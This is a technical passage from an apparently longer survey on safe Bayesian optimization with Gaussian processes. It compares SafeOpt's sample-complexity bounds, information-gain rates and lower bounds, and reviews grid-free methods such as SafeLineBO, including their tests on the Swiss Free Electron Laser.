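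If the grid for the same function instead has 100 values per axis and the reachable region keeps its shape, the region contains four times as many points and the bound rises to about 35 million. In six dimensions, the same refinement would multiply the bound by 64. As the spacing approaches zero, the bound approaches infinity. The function stays the same, though, and a measurement at an old grid point gives almost as much information about the new points beside it as about the old point. This part of the bound therefore comes more from the method of proof than from the difficulty of the problem.

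A later analysis avoids the factor altogether. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, study a learner that explores a continuous space and measures only certified points where the confidence interval is at least ε wide. They add up the squared widths over the whole run, without dividing it into stages. If the learner takes n such measurements, then

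n·ε² ≤ sum of the squared widths ≤ C·β²·γ

and so n ≤ C·β²·γ/ε². With the numbers above, the limit is about 6,900 measurements for the whole run, however many points a grid would have had.

Prajapat and colleagues point out that this argument works for any rule that measures only where the width is at least ε. SafeOpt follows such a rule if it stops once the width at every candidate is below ε. To ensure the safe set is then complete, the learner should repeat the certification step until it adds nothing more, which takes computation but no measurements. The same short sum therefore also bounds the number of measurements SafeOpt takes, and the size of the reachable set no longer appears in the bound.

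Many SafeOpt-type guarantees still include the factor. It appears in Berkenkamp and colleagues' bound for several constraints, where the information gain also has to cover q + 1 measurements per experiment. When Sui and colleagues certify decisions directly from the GP's lower bound, the factor is larger: |D|, the size of the whole grid. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) extends SafeOpt to heavy-tailed noise, and its theorem contains |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 because its proof follows the earlier ones. In a robot simulation, their method tuned two parameters in 200 experiments without a safety violation.

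### Information gain

With the reachable set gone, d can still enter the bound through γ. The information gain is the most that n measurements can reveal about the function, for the best possible choice of measurement points A:

γ_n = the maximum over A of ½·log det(I + K_A/s²)

K_A is the matrix of kernel values between the points in A. The log determinant is large when the points are nearly unrelated and much smaller when they are so closely related that each measurement mostly repeats the others.

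For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, one measurement gives ½·log(101), or about 2.31 units of information. Two measurements at unrelated points give twice that, 4.62. Two measurements at the same point give 2.65, because the second only averages out some of the noise.

A space with more dimensions has room for many more unrelated points. The squared exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, is

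k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²))

where l is the length-scale. If l = 0.1 and each parameter runs from 0 to 1, points a third of a unit apart have a correlation below 0.004. Four such values fit on each axis, which gives 16 nearly unrelated points in two dimensions and about a million in ten. Until the learner has used them all, each measurement can add almost the full 2.31 units. In ten dimensions, γ therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of measurements up to about a million, and up to that point the bound cannot guarantee that the learner has finished.

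Theoretical results describe what happens as the number of measurements T becomes very large. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues derived the original rates in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). Vakili and colleagues found a more general method in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), which gives a tighter rate for Matérn kernels, a family that also includes rougher functions. The parameter ν controls the smoothness. The drone's kernel had ν = 3/2, and as ν grows the family approaches the squared exponential kernel. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) states the tighter rates in the form shown here.

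| Kernel | Original rate for γ | Tighter rate for γ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | (log T)^(d+1) | (log T)^(d+1) |
| Matérn | T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) · log T | T^(d/(2ν+d)) · (log T)^(2ν/(2ν+d)) |

These rates leave out constant factors, which can depend on d and on the length-scale. They also require a compact decision space (for a set of parameters, one that is closed and bounded), as *Bayesian Analysis of Combinatorial Gaussian Process Bandits* (2023) notes. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (2026) reports that researchers now know sharp rates for six kernels, including these two.

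The tighter rates depend on how many patterns the learner can detect. A function under one of these kernels is a sum of patterns, from broad slopes to fine ripples, and the finer patterns have smaller weights. With T measurements, the learner can detect only patterns whose weight is above roughly 1/T. The number of patterns up to a fineness of m grows as m^d, because a pattern can vary along each of the d axes.

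Under the squared exponential kernel, the weights shrink exponentially with fineness, so only patterns up to a fineness of about log T matter. There are about (log T)^d such patterns, and each contributes up to log T units of information, for a total of up to about (log T)^(d+1). Under a Matérn kernel, the weights shrink only as m^−(2ν+d), where m is the fineness, so patterns up to a fineness of T^(1/(2ν+d)) matter. There are about T^(d/(2ν+d)) of these.

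For the squared exponential kernel, the term (log T)^(d+1) grows exponentially with d when T is fixed, because each extra dimension multiplies it by log T, which is about 7 for a thousand measurements. Srinivas and colleagues observe that d appears only in the exponent of log T, and conclude that smoothness "effectively combats the curse of dimensionality". Their conclusion is true of the growth in T when d is fixed.

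γ grows at most linearly with T, so the (log T)^(d+1) bound is of little use while it exceeds T. Ignoring constants, it stays below T from about 94 measurements in two dimensions, 330,000 in four and 5 × 10^17 in ten. For a linear kernel, γ grows only as d·log T.

### How the information gain limits the guarantee

The information gain γ also affects β, so it enters the sample bound twice. Sui and colleagues set β² to 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ), where B limits the squared norm of the function and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With γ = 10, t = 100, δ = 0.1 and a modest B, β is nearly 1,000. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a later formula, β = B + 4s·√(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)), in which B limits the norm itself. With the same γ and δ, B = 1 and a noise level of s = 0.1, β is about 2.5. The later formula is much less conservative, but β² still grows in proportion to γ once γ is large, so the number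 of measurements must exceed a multiple of γ²/ε².

For the squared exponential kernel, this gives a bound of 1/ε² times a power of log(1/ε), and the power increases with d. For a Matérn kernel the consequences are more severe. Leaving out logarithms and the reachable-set factor, the bound grows as (1/ε)^p, where

p = 2(2ν + a)/(2ν − a)

with a = d(d+1) for the original rate and a = d for the tighter one. When a reaches 2ν, γ² may grow as fast as the number of measurements, and the rate no longer yields a finite bound.

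| Smoothness ν | Dimension d | p from the original rate | p from the tighter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 3/2 | 2 | no finite bound | 10 |
| 3/2 | 3 | no finite bound | no finite bound |
| 5/2 | 1 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 5/2 | 2 | no finite bound | 4.7 |
| 5/2 | 3 | no finite bound | 8 |
| 5/2 | 4 | no finite bound | 18 |
| 5/2 | 5 | no finite bound | no finite bound |

The drone had two gains and ν = 3/2, and it needed 30 flights. For that case on a continuous space, the rate available when Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt gives no finite bound on the number of evaluations. The tighter rate gives a bound of (1/ε)^10, which is ten billion at ε = 0.1, before constants. With a third gain, even the tighter rate would give no finite bound.

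Prajapat and colleagues assume that β²·γ grows more slowly than the number of measurements, and they describe this as unrestrictive for common kernels whose weights shrink fast enough. The rates above guarantee this for a Matérn kernel only if 2ν is greater than d. For that guarantee, a user with ten parameters would need ν above 5, which means assuming a much smoother function than the drone's kernel implied.

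A finite grid always restores a finite bound. Sui and colleagues note that γ is at most |D|·log(1 + t·|D|·k_max/s²), where k_max is the largest value of k(x, x). For a fixed grid, this grows only logarithmically with the number of measurements t, but it grows at least in proportion to the number of grid points, so the bound again depends on N^d.

### Which cost the 2019 claim describes

Usmanova and colleagues attribute SafeOpt's exponential dependence on d to its grid. They are right about computation and memory on a continuous space, since the algorithm has to process every grid point whatever the function looks like.

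However, they probably mean measurements, since they turn to arithmetic only in their next paragraph. Their claim then fits the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| in the 2015 theorem, which grows with the number of grid points. That factor is weak evidence about how many measurements SafeOpt needs, because the whole-run argument removes it without changing how SafeOpt chooses its experiments.

The information gain, which does not come from the grid, is a better reason to expect trouble in high dimensions. The explanation Usmanova and colleagues give in their introduction is closer to this one. They attribute the poor scaling of GP methods to their generality, since these methods can handle nonconvex problems. But the reachable-set factor and the information gain both appear in upper bounds on the number of measurements SafeOpt could need in the worst case. Proving that a safe learner needs exponentially many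 would require a lower bound.

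## Why smoothness alone cannot avoid exponential cost

A lower bound on the number of measurements applies to every method, with or without a grid. To prove one, theorists look for a large set of functions that all give the same measurements until the learner happens to measure in the right place. If the learner knows only that its function is smooth, such sets exist and can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

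### A dip between the measurements

The simplest version of the argument comes from Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin's work on the complexity of optimization, and Nesterov presents it in his textbook on convex optimization. The learner must minimize a function on the unit cube, where each of the d parameters runs from 0 to 1. The function has a known Lipschitz constant L, the learner can measure its values without noise, and there are no safety constraints.

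Suppose every measurement so far has returned 0. Divide each axis into p equal parts, where p is the largest whole number that does not exceed L/(2ε). This gives p^d cells, whose sides are at least 2ε/L long. If the learner has taken fewer than p^d measurements, at least one cell has no measurement inside it. Let c be the centre of that cell, and consider the function

f(x) = min{0, L·‖x − c‖ − ε}

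where ‖x − c‖ is the largest difference in any one coordinate. This function equals −ε at c, rises with slope L, and reaches 0 at a distance of ε/L, which is still within the cell. Everywhere else it is 0. It also has Lipschitz constant L under ordinary distance, because ordinary distance is never smaller than the largest coordinate difference.

The measurements fit this function as well as one that is 0 everywhere. A learner that stops now and reports one of its measured decisions may therefore miss the minimum by ε. No method can guarantee an error below ε with fewer than p^d measurements.

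If L = 2 and ε = 0.1, then p = 10 and there are 10^d cells, each with room for a dip 0.1 deep and 0.1 wide. The number of cells is 100 in two dimensions, a million in six and ten billion in ten.

Choosing the measurements at random doesn't help much. If the dip is equally likely to be in any cell, n measurements find it with a probability of at most n/10^d. Exact gradients don't help either, because the gradient outside the dip is zero. (A convex function cannot hide a dip like this, because it would have to slope down towards the dip from everywhere else.)

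For this class of functions, a grid is about as good as any method can be. If the learner measures the centre of each of the 10^d cells, every decision is within 0.05 of a measured one in each coordinate. If L = 2 also holds when distance is defined as the largest difference in any coordinate, the lowest measured value is within 0.1 of the minimum.

### Costs of the algorithm and costs of the problem

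The complexity of a problem is the amount of resources the best possible method needs for the hardest function in the class. A particular algorithm may use more than this, and a better algorithm can remove only the excess. The complexity itself falls only if the learner can assume more about the function. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) makes this point about approximating functions. If a class of smooth functions has exponential complexity, no approximation method can avoid it, including neural networks.

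SafeOpt's computation on a grid is largely due to the algorithm, because it grows as N^d however simple the true function is. To find out how many of SafeOpt's measurements are unavoidable, we need a lower bound on the number any algorithm would need for the functions SafeOpt assumes, which have a bounded norm under a kernel.

### Lower bounds for Gaussian-process optimization

Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved such bounds for the two most common kernels. Their learner maximizes a function on the unit cube from noisy values, with no safety constraint. Its reported decision must be within ε of the best on average. With the function's norm at most B and a noise variance of s², the number of measurements must grow at least as fast as

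(s²/ε²)·(B/ε)^(d/ν) for the Matérn kernel with smoothness ν

(s²/ε²)·(log(B/ε))^(d/2) for the squared exponential kernel

The proof adapts the hidden-dip argument to noisy measurements, with a bump in place of the dip. Scarlett and colleagues build a set of functions that each have one bump, 2ε high, in a different cell of the cube. Every function is below ε outside its own cell, so a decision that is good enough for one function is never good enough for another. The learner must therefore work out which cell contains the bump. Telling a bump of that height from noise takes about s²/ε² measurements in any one cell, so the total is roughly s²/ε² times the number of cells.

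The kernel limits the number of cells because a narrow bump has a large norm. Under a Matérn kernel, a bump of height ε and width w has a norm of roughly ε/w^ν, so a norm bound of B requires a width of at least about (ε/B)^(1/ν). A larger ν raises this minimum width, so fewer bumps fit. Under the squared exponential kernel, the norm grows so quickly as bumps narrow that the minimum width shrinks only as 1/√(log(B/ε)).

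The table gives the number of possible places for the dip or bump when ε = 0.1 and B = 1, with all constant factors set to 1 in the kernel rows.

| Assumption | Number of places | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, L = 2 | (L/2ε)^d | 100 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | (1/ε)^(d/ν) | 22 | 4,600,000 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | (1/ε)^(d/ν) | 6.3 | 10,000 |
| Squared exponential | (log 1/ε)^(d/2) | 2.3 | 65 |

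With s = 1, noise multiplies the counts in the last three rows by 1/ε², which is 100. In ten dimensions this gives about 460 million measurements for the rougher Matérn kernel and 6,500 for the squared exponential. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of places by 10 in the first row, 4.6 in the second, 2.5 in the third and 1.5 in the last. All four formulas grow exponentially with d, but with enough smoothness the growth is slow.

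*Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (Iwazaki, 2026) strengthened the 2017 bound for that kernel by raising its logarithmic factor to (log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε))^d when the decision space is the surface of a sphere. At ε = 0.001, each extra dimension multiplies this factor by 3.6, up from 2.6. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* then extended the stronger rate to the cube, but for the total shortfall over all measurements, not the quality of the final answer. According to *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (2026), the 2017 bound was probably too weak because its proof relied on Fourier transforms.

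For both kernels, the best methods without safety constraints now nearly match these lower bounds. Iwazaki reports that the remaining gaps are logarithmic factors that do not depend on the dimension, at least on the sphere for the squared exponential kernel. The growth in measurements therefore comes mostly from the problem itself, not from the methods.

SafeOpt's guarantee is much weaker than the lower bound allows. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, the lower bound grows as (1/ε)^3.3 in two dimensions and (1/ε)^4 in three. SafeOpt's bound, even with the tighter rate for the information gain, grows as (1/ε)^10 in two dimensions and does not exist in three. Smoothness alone does not explain this difference, so it must come from SafeOpt, its analysis or the safety requirement.

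### What the constants hide

The Lipschitz bound is an exact count, but the GP bounds are rates that Scarlett and colleagues prove for small ε, with d, ν and the length-scale l held fixed. The constants in these bounds can depend on d, and so can how small ε must be for the bounds to hold.

For the squared exponential kernel, the formula for the number of bumps contains the factor (1/l)^d, so a shorter length-scale can make the problem far harder. The formula also requires ε to be less than a multiple of B·(2πl²)^(d/4). With l = 0.1, B = 1 and d = 10, ε must be below about 0.0005, so the bound does not apply to ε = 0.1.

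Another constant comes from the edges of the bumps. Under the squared exponential kernel, a function that is exactly zero outside one cell has an infinite norm, so each bump needs a small tail that extends across the cube. The proof requires the sum of these tails to be small. One step bounds the sum by a quantity that grows as 1.64^d, and the final bound divides by the square of a constant of this kind. This could cancel the growth by a factor of 1.5 per dimension in the table.

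So the theorem proves that improving the accuracy increases the required number of samples by a larger factor with every added dimension. It does not strictly prove that the number of samples needed at a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with d. For ν = 3/2, halving ε multiplies the Matérn bound by about 10 in two dimensions and by about 400 in ten dimensions, whatever the constants are.

*Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) describes a fixed-accuracy result for a related task, approximating a function everywhere instead of finding its best point. Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski proved that, for infinitely differentiable functions, any method needs at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements to achieve any error below 1, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. That is 1,024 measurements for d = 20 and about a million for d = 40.

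*Approximation of Functions* (2026) explains that the functions behind this theorem are linear in each variable separately. Such a function can contain products like x₁x₂x₃, so it can have up to 2^d coefficients. If there are more free coefficients than measurements, some nonzero function in the class is zero at every measured point. A truly linear function has no product terms, so it has only d + 1 coefficients, or 21 for d = 20.

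### When the constraint matters

These lower bounds are for problems without safety constraints. They still apply to a safe learner when every decision is safe and the learner knows this from the start, because the problem is then ordinary optimization. A safe method guaranteed to work for every function under a kernel has to cover this case too.

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues used this kind of reduction to prove a lower bound for safe exploration. Their learner controls a system, such as a drone, whose response to commands is partly unknown. It must always keep the system's state within set limits and can never reset the system. The proof uses a special case in which the next state depends only on the command and the reward is the next state. Choosing the best command is then GP optimization, so the 2017 bounds apply,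 with the number of state variables in place of d. For the squared exponential kernel, their method needs at most about (1/ε²)·(log 1/ε)^(2d) measurements. The lower bound has the same form, with exponent d/2 instead of 2d. Safety doesn't matter in the special case, so the bound excludes any extra measurements needed to stay safe.

That extra cost can be exponential by itself. Suppose the learner knows that the reward is exactly x₁, the first parameter. The learner starts at low values of x₁, and an unsafe wall across the middle of the cube separates it from the high values. The wall may have one safe passage. The safety function g equals 2ε along the centre of the passage and falls off to the sides with slope L. Decisions are safe where g is at least 0, so the passage is 4ε/L wide. The learner can get through in small steps, because a value of 2ε leaves a margin after allowing ε for error.

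From the near side, the learner cannot distinguish a wall with a passage from a solid one unless it measures close to the entrance. The wall extends along d − 1 axes, so there are about (L/4ε)^(d−1) possible entrances. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, there are 5 in two dimensions and about 2 million in ten. Until the learner checks all of them, it cannot be sure it has found the best reachable decision. A learner that ignored safety would have tried x₁ = 1 immediately instead of searching for an entrance.

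In general, an active constraint adds the task of learning a boundary. *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) studies how many noise-free measurements it takes to find all the points where a function equals a given value. Such a set usually has d − 1 dimensions, whereas the best decision is typically a single point. Finding the optimum can take anywhere from about log(1/ε) to (1/ε)^d measurements, depending on the function's shape near it. For the boundary of a Lipschitz function, the worst case is also of order (1/ε)^d, and Bachoc and colleagues expect the number of measurements to depend heavily on d more generally because the set is so large. But a linear constraint is easy to learn even though its boundary also has d − 1 dimensions, so the difficulty doesn't depend only on the boundary's size.

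In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) propose a learner that first samples at random from a known safe set until it has certified a region large enough to contain the best decision, and only then starts to optimize. They prove upper bounds on the total shortfall that include a term proportional to the length of the first phase.

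Lower bounds that include the measurements needed to expand the safe set are harder to prove. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) gives a lower bound for a linear problem in which the learner must identify the best safe option. The bound covers only the measurements needed to confirm the best option for someone who already knows which one it is. A real learner must also decide which options to prove safe or unsafe first, and a poor order can waste many measurements. The paper concludes that standard proof techniques seem unable to account for this, and it conjectures that a stronger bound is possible.

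Extra structure can remove the problem of hidden passages. In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett (2022) require the function to stay below a threshold and assume that it never decreases as one parameter, the safety variable, rises. In a drug trial, the safety variable could be the dose and the function toxicity. If a dose of zero is safe for every patient, the learner can lower the dose, move to a different type of patient, and raise it again. Every safe decision is then reachable, and the learner does not need to track expanders. The guarantee also depends less on the size of the decision space than SafeOpt's does. The function may still vary in complicated ways with the other parameters, so this assumption does not remove the growth in information gain.

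### Are worst cases rare?

One objection is that real functions are seldom flat except for a single narrow bump. Safe learners have succeeded on problems with far more parameters than the lower bounds would suggest. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* reports tuning up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, a large X-ray source, while keeping electron losses within limits.

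Its analysis helps explain how this is possible. Some of the laser's parameters are redundant, so certain combined changes have no effect on the result. The number of directions that matter is called the effective dimension, k. When k is small, the good decisions fill a much larger part of the space than in the worst case, where they form an isolated spike. The method's global guarantee then requires about (1/ε)^((k−1)/2) searches along random lines. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.1 this is 100 searches for k = 5 and ten billion for k = 21. The method also converges quickly near a local optimum where the function is strongly curved, but that optimum may not be the best one overall.

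The objection is right about many individual problems, and a worst-case bound is a poor predictor of how long a particular run will take. But the bound does limit what we can guarantee about a method. A guarantee that assumes only smoothness must also hold for functions with hidden bumps. If the functions in some application are easier, the guarantee can improve only if we add an assumption about what makes them easier, such as a low effective dimension or a safety variable. Prajapat and colleagues likewise note that specific subclasses of their problem may allow better bounds.

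Hard functions aren't always rare, either. A function drawn at random from a GP with a squared exponential kernel and a length-scale of 0.1 has peaks and valleys throughout a ten-dimensional cube, and its highest value could be at any of the cube's million or so nearly unrelated points. To find it, a learner would have to measure about half of them on average. A longer length-scale would make the search much shorter, but the user would be assuming a much simpler function.

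## Gaussian-process methods that avoid the full grid

SafeOpt examines every grid point before each measurement. The lower bounds count only the measurements over a whole run, so a better algorithm can avoid this computation. SafeOpt uses each pass over the grid only to find the most uncertain decision among the potential maximizers and expanders. Several later methods search for this decision, or a substitute, directly in the continuous space.

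### Searching with a swarm or a solver

In 2017, Duivenvoorden and colleagues replaced the grid with particle swarms. A particle swarm is a group of candidate points that move through the space, each drawn towards the best place it has visited and the best place any of them has found. The user chooses the number of particles, so a round no longer involves N^d points. According to Zagorowska and colleagues, the method keeps SafeOpt's confidence intervals but changes the rule for choosing the next decision, and the swarm needs extra adjustments to work well. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes the method's safety guarantees as heuristic. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* that it also has no exploration guarantee.

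*Efficient sample selection for safe learning* keeps SafeOpt's own selection rule and rewrites it as a series of continuous optimization problems. To find the best potential maximizer, a solver looks for the most uncertain safe decision whose upper bound is high enough. To find the best expander, it searches over pairs of decisions, x and x′:

maximize the uncertainty at x, where x is in the safe set, x′ is outside it, and an optimistic measurement at x would certify x′

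With d parameters, this problem has 2d variables. If no expanders exist, no pair meets the last condition, so the method turns that condition into a penalty. The solver can then always return a pair, and the learner checks afterwards whether x is an expander.

The paper's solver, pattern search, tries points a certain distance from its current best point, doubles the distance after an improvement, halves it after a failure, and stops when the distance is small enough. In a simulation with three controller gains, this version reached a cost of 3.4 in 17 seconds. SafeOpt on a grid of 2,500 points took 56 seconds to reach a cost of 4.3.

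Safety is easy to check at a single point, because the learner only has to compute the GP's bounds there. So an imperfect solver need not cause an unsafe measurement if the learner checks the final point exactly. But the solver can miss an expander that exists, which can make the learner stop too early. The paper leaves the solver's effect on convergence and on the safety guarantees to future work.

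Later simulations by Zagorowska and colleagues show how much the solver's starting point matters. Their software samples points across the space and pairs each safe one with the nearest uncertified one, to start the search for expanders near the edge of the safe set. The final safe set covered 31% of the space with 100 evenly spread sample points but only 0.3% with 700, because the search with 700 stayed close to the initial safe decisions. Both runs still found the same gains. One run with 300 random points stopped after two rounds at one of its initial settings, with an objective value of 20, while the other runs lowered it to 5.7.

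On a real motion stage with four gains, the grid-free version had an average position error of 23 in the paper's scaled units, compared with 53 for the machine's built-in tuner and 137 for SafeOpt on a grid. The comparison with the grid is uneven because the researchers stopped the slow grid run halfway.

The GP's bounds can have many peaks, so a solver guaranteed to find the best pair might have to evaluate the model at exponentially many points. Swarms and local solvers avoid that computation by giving up the guarantee.

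### Measuring what reveals the most about safety

Instead of the most uncertain candidate, Bottero and colleagues choose the measurement that should reveal the most about whether some other decision is safe. With the safety threshold at zero, they measure the uncertainty about the safety of a decision z by its entropy, which is approximately

H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp( −(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π·ln 2) )

If μ(z) is zero, z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and H(z) is 0.69. If μ(z) is two standard deviations above zero, z is almost certainly safe, and H(z) is 0.11. The learner looks for a safe decision x and a decision z, which need not be safe, such that measuring x would reduce H(z) the most on average. A formula gives this expected reduction, so a solver can maximize it without a grid or a Lipschitz constant. The search again has 2d variables and may have many local optima.

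The learner certifies decisions directly from the GP's lower bound, with the same safety guarantee as the version of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant. The exploration guarantee is weaker than the original SafeOpt's. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the variance everywhere inside it eventually falls below any chosen level, but they don't prove that the safe set will contain everything the learner could have reached.

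Their bound on the number of measurements is also far too large to be useful. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, predictions may lie up to one prior standard deviation from the threshold, and the target variance is 0.01. The bound then exceeds 10^21 measurements regardless of the dimension.

The experiments are more encouraging. For every Lipschitz constant that Bottero and colleagues tried on 100 random functions of two parameters, the method certified at least as much of the space as StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt that finishes exploring before it optimizes. They also used it to explore the safe gains of simulated controllers with two and three parameters, and a synthetic safety function with five. For nine and ten parameters, they confined each search to a random line, an idea from SafeLineBO.

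### Safe sets made of balls

Solver-based methods show that the learner needs only one good member of each of SafeOpt's maximizer and expander sets, and that it can search for that member in a continuous space. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it argues that these sets force SafeOpt to use a discrete domain because the algorithm has to compute both before choosing from them. Expanders still make the search harder, because whether x is an expander depends on other points in the domain.

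The paper's alternative, LoS-GP-UCB, drops both sets. Like the SafeOpt variant LoSBO, it certifies decisions using only a known Lipschitz constant L and a known limit E on the noise. A measurement y at a decision x then certifies every decision within a distance of

r = (y − E − h)/L

where h is the safety threshold. The safe set is a union of balls, with about one ball per measurement. In each ball, the learner runs a gradient-based search from several starting points for the highest upper bound μ + βσ, and it measures the best decision found in any ball. After 100 measurements it has about 100 balls to search, however many parameters there are.

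The GP plays no part in certifying decisions, so a poor kernel or a poor value of β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. The paper shows the advantage of this by running ordinary SafeOpt with the common choice β = 2 on 100 random functions of one parameter, 10,000 times each. About 4% of all runs broke the safety constraint, and on the worst function 29% did. LoSBO, which works on a grid, had no violations.

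LoS-GP-UCB has no exploration guarantee. It doesn't use expanders, so it can get stuck in the same way as SAFE-UCB. In one-dimensional tests it did only slightly worse than LoSBO, and better than a version of SafeOpt with rigorous confidence intervals. The tests on functions with two, six and ten parameters compared it only with random search.

The few balls being searched may also cover little of the space. A ball of radius 0.25 covers 20% of a unit square, but only about 2.4 millionths of a ten-dimensional unit cube. The learner can still follow a chain of balls towards a better decision, but certifying the whole safe region could take an enormous number of measurements.

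### SafeOpt on one line at a time

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* avoids the full grid by searching one line at a time. Its basic method, LineBO, draws a line in a random direction through the best decision so far. It runs Bayesian optimization along the line until it has found the best decision there to within ε, moves to that decision, and draws another line. SafeLineBO does the same but uses SafeOpt on each line. A line needs perhaps a thousand grid points, whether the problem has two parameters or 40.

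A single GP can cover the whole space, so measurements on earlier lines help with later ones. The lines can also follow the coordinate axes or an estimate of the function's direction of fastest improvement.

The paper proves two convergence rates, both for LineBO without safety constraints. The global rate applies to any sufficiently smooth function and depends on its effective dimension, k. After K random lines, the error is at most about

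(1/K)^(2/(k−1)) + ε

The exponent comes from the probability that a random line passes through the near-optimal decisions. Close to its minimum, a smooth function rises no faster than some quadratic, so the decisions whose value is within τ of the minimum include a ball of radius about √τ in the k directions that matter. A random line hits a ball of radius r with probability about r^(k−1). Setting r = √τ gives a probability of about τ^((k−1)/2), and so the (1/τ)^((k−1)/2) lines mentioned earlier.

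LineBO adapts to a low effective dimension k without requiring the user to supply k, unlike some earlier methods. But its global rate is still exponential in k. The paper attributes this to random exploration and describes it as the best one can hope for in the worst case.

The local rate is much better. It applies where the function is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. On average, a random direction captures 1/d of the squared length of the gradient. An exact search along one line therefore removes, on average, at least a fraction 1/(c·d) of the remaining error, where c is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The number of lines needed grows in proportion to d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

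The small errors left on each line add up, so the learner must solve each line to within about ε/(c·d) to finish within about ε. With a squared exponential kernel, and leaving out c and logarithms, this takes about (d/ε)² measurements per line. The total is then about d·(d/ε)² = d³/ε². Put the other way round, the error after T measurements is about

d^(3/2) · √(log T / T)

This is polynomial in d, and Usmanova and colleagues' 2019 bound on constraint measurements also grows as d³/ε². For 40 parameters and ε = 0.1, d³/ε² is 6.4 million before constants, so it is more useful as a rate of growth than as an estimate for a real machine.

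The local rate holds only while the learner stays in one strongly convex region. Until it finds the right region, only the slow global rate applies.

### Where straight lines fail

SafeLineBO inherits SafeOpt's safety guarantee on every line, but not its guarantee of finding the best reachable decision. The paper gives the example of a two-dimensional problem with a U-shaped safe set, which SafeOpt can solve but SafeLineBO cannot.

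Suppose the learner starts at the top of the left arm of the U, where the reward is 1. The reward is 2 at the top of the right arm and close to 0 everywhere else in the U. A horizontal line leads into the unsafe gap between the arms, so the learner has to stop at the edge of the gap. A line down the left arm is safe, but every decision on it is worse than the starting point. LineBO always draws its next line through the best decision so far, so it never leaves the top of the left arm. SafeOpt would measure the poor decisions at the edge of its safe set because they are expanders, so it could move down the left arm, along the bottom and up the right arm.

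The failure cannot happen if the safe set is convex, because the straight path from the starting point to the best decision is then safe. It also cannot happen if the decisions better than the starting point are all safe and form a convex set. The paper suggests the limitation may not be severe in practice, particularly if constraint violations are unlikely near the optimum. However, it gives no convergence rate for SafeLineBO, even when the safe set is convex.

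### Benchmarks and the Swiss Free Electron Laser

The SafeLineBO paper tested LineBO on standard functions with two and six parameters and a bell-shaped function with ten, all with substantial noise. Without constraints, LineBO was competitive with established methods, and on the ten-parameter function it outperformed both GP-UCB and CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary method. It remained competitive when the two- and six-parameter functions were given 10 and 14 extra parameters, respectively, that had no effect. In a separate timing test with ten parameters, each LineBO step took roughly a tenth as long to compute as a step of full-scale Bayesian optimization.

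For the tests with safety constraints, the researchers set a limit on the objective itself. They compared their line methods with SafeOpt on the two-parameter function and with its particle-swarm version on the functions with more parameters. The line methods clearly did better than both. But the bell-shaped function suits them well, because its safe region is a ball, so a straight line between any two safe points stays safe. Performance also depended strongly on the starting point, so the published results are averages over random safe starts.

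Operators of the Swiss Free Electron Laser must regularly retune settings such as magnet currents and beam positions to raise the energy of its X-ray pulses. Experts chose 5 to 40 parameters for the tests. A measurement took less than half a second, so an algorithm that needed several seconds to choose each setting would have wasted most of the machine's time.

The researchers detuned the machine, then ran LineBO and Nelder–Mead, a classical search method, twice each from the same starting point. LineBO improved the pulse energy faster and reached a higher final value. Limited machine time ruled out a larger comparison.

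The paper's abstract mentions the 40 parameters and the safety constraints together, but the paper provides only weak evidence for a safe run with 40 parameters. The 40-parameter result is a single successful run, labelled LineBO rather than SafeLineBO in its caption. The safety evidence comes from a separate comparison of the two methods, in which SafeLineBO kept the pulse energy above a required minimum. SafeLineBO also converged faster, which the researchers attribute to the constraint narrowing the search. None of the experiments focused on electron losses, the other important safety limit, because the loss monitors were unavailable.

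### Hundreds or thousands of parameters

More recent work has gone far beyond 40 parameters by assuming that only a few combinations of them matter and by accepting some unsafe measurements. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduced HdSafeBO, a method for controlling bodies with many muscles. It compresses each decision into a shorter list of numbers and fits its GPs in this smaller space. It then searches a box around the best safe decision so far, enlarging the box after repeated successes and shrinking it after repeated failures.

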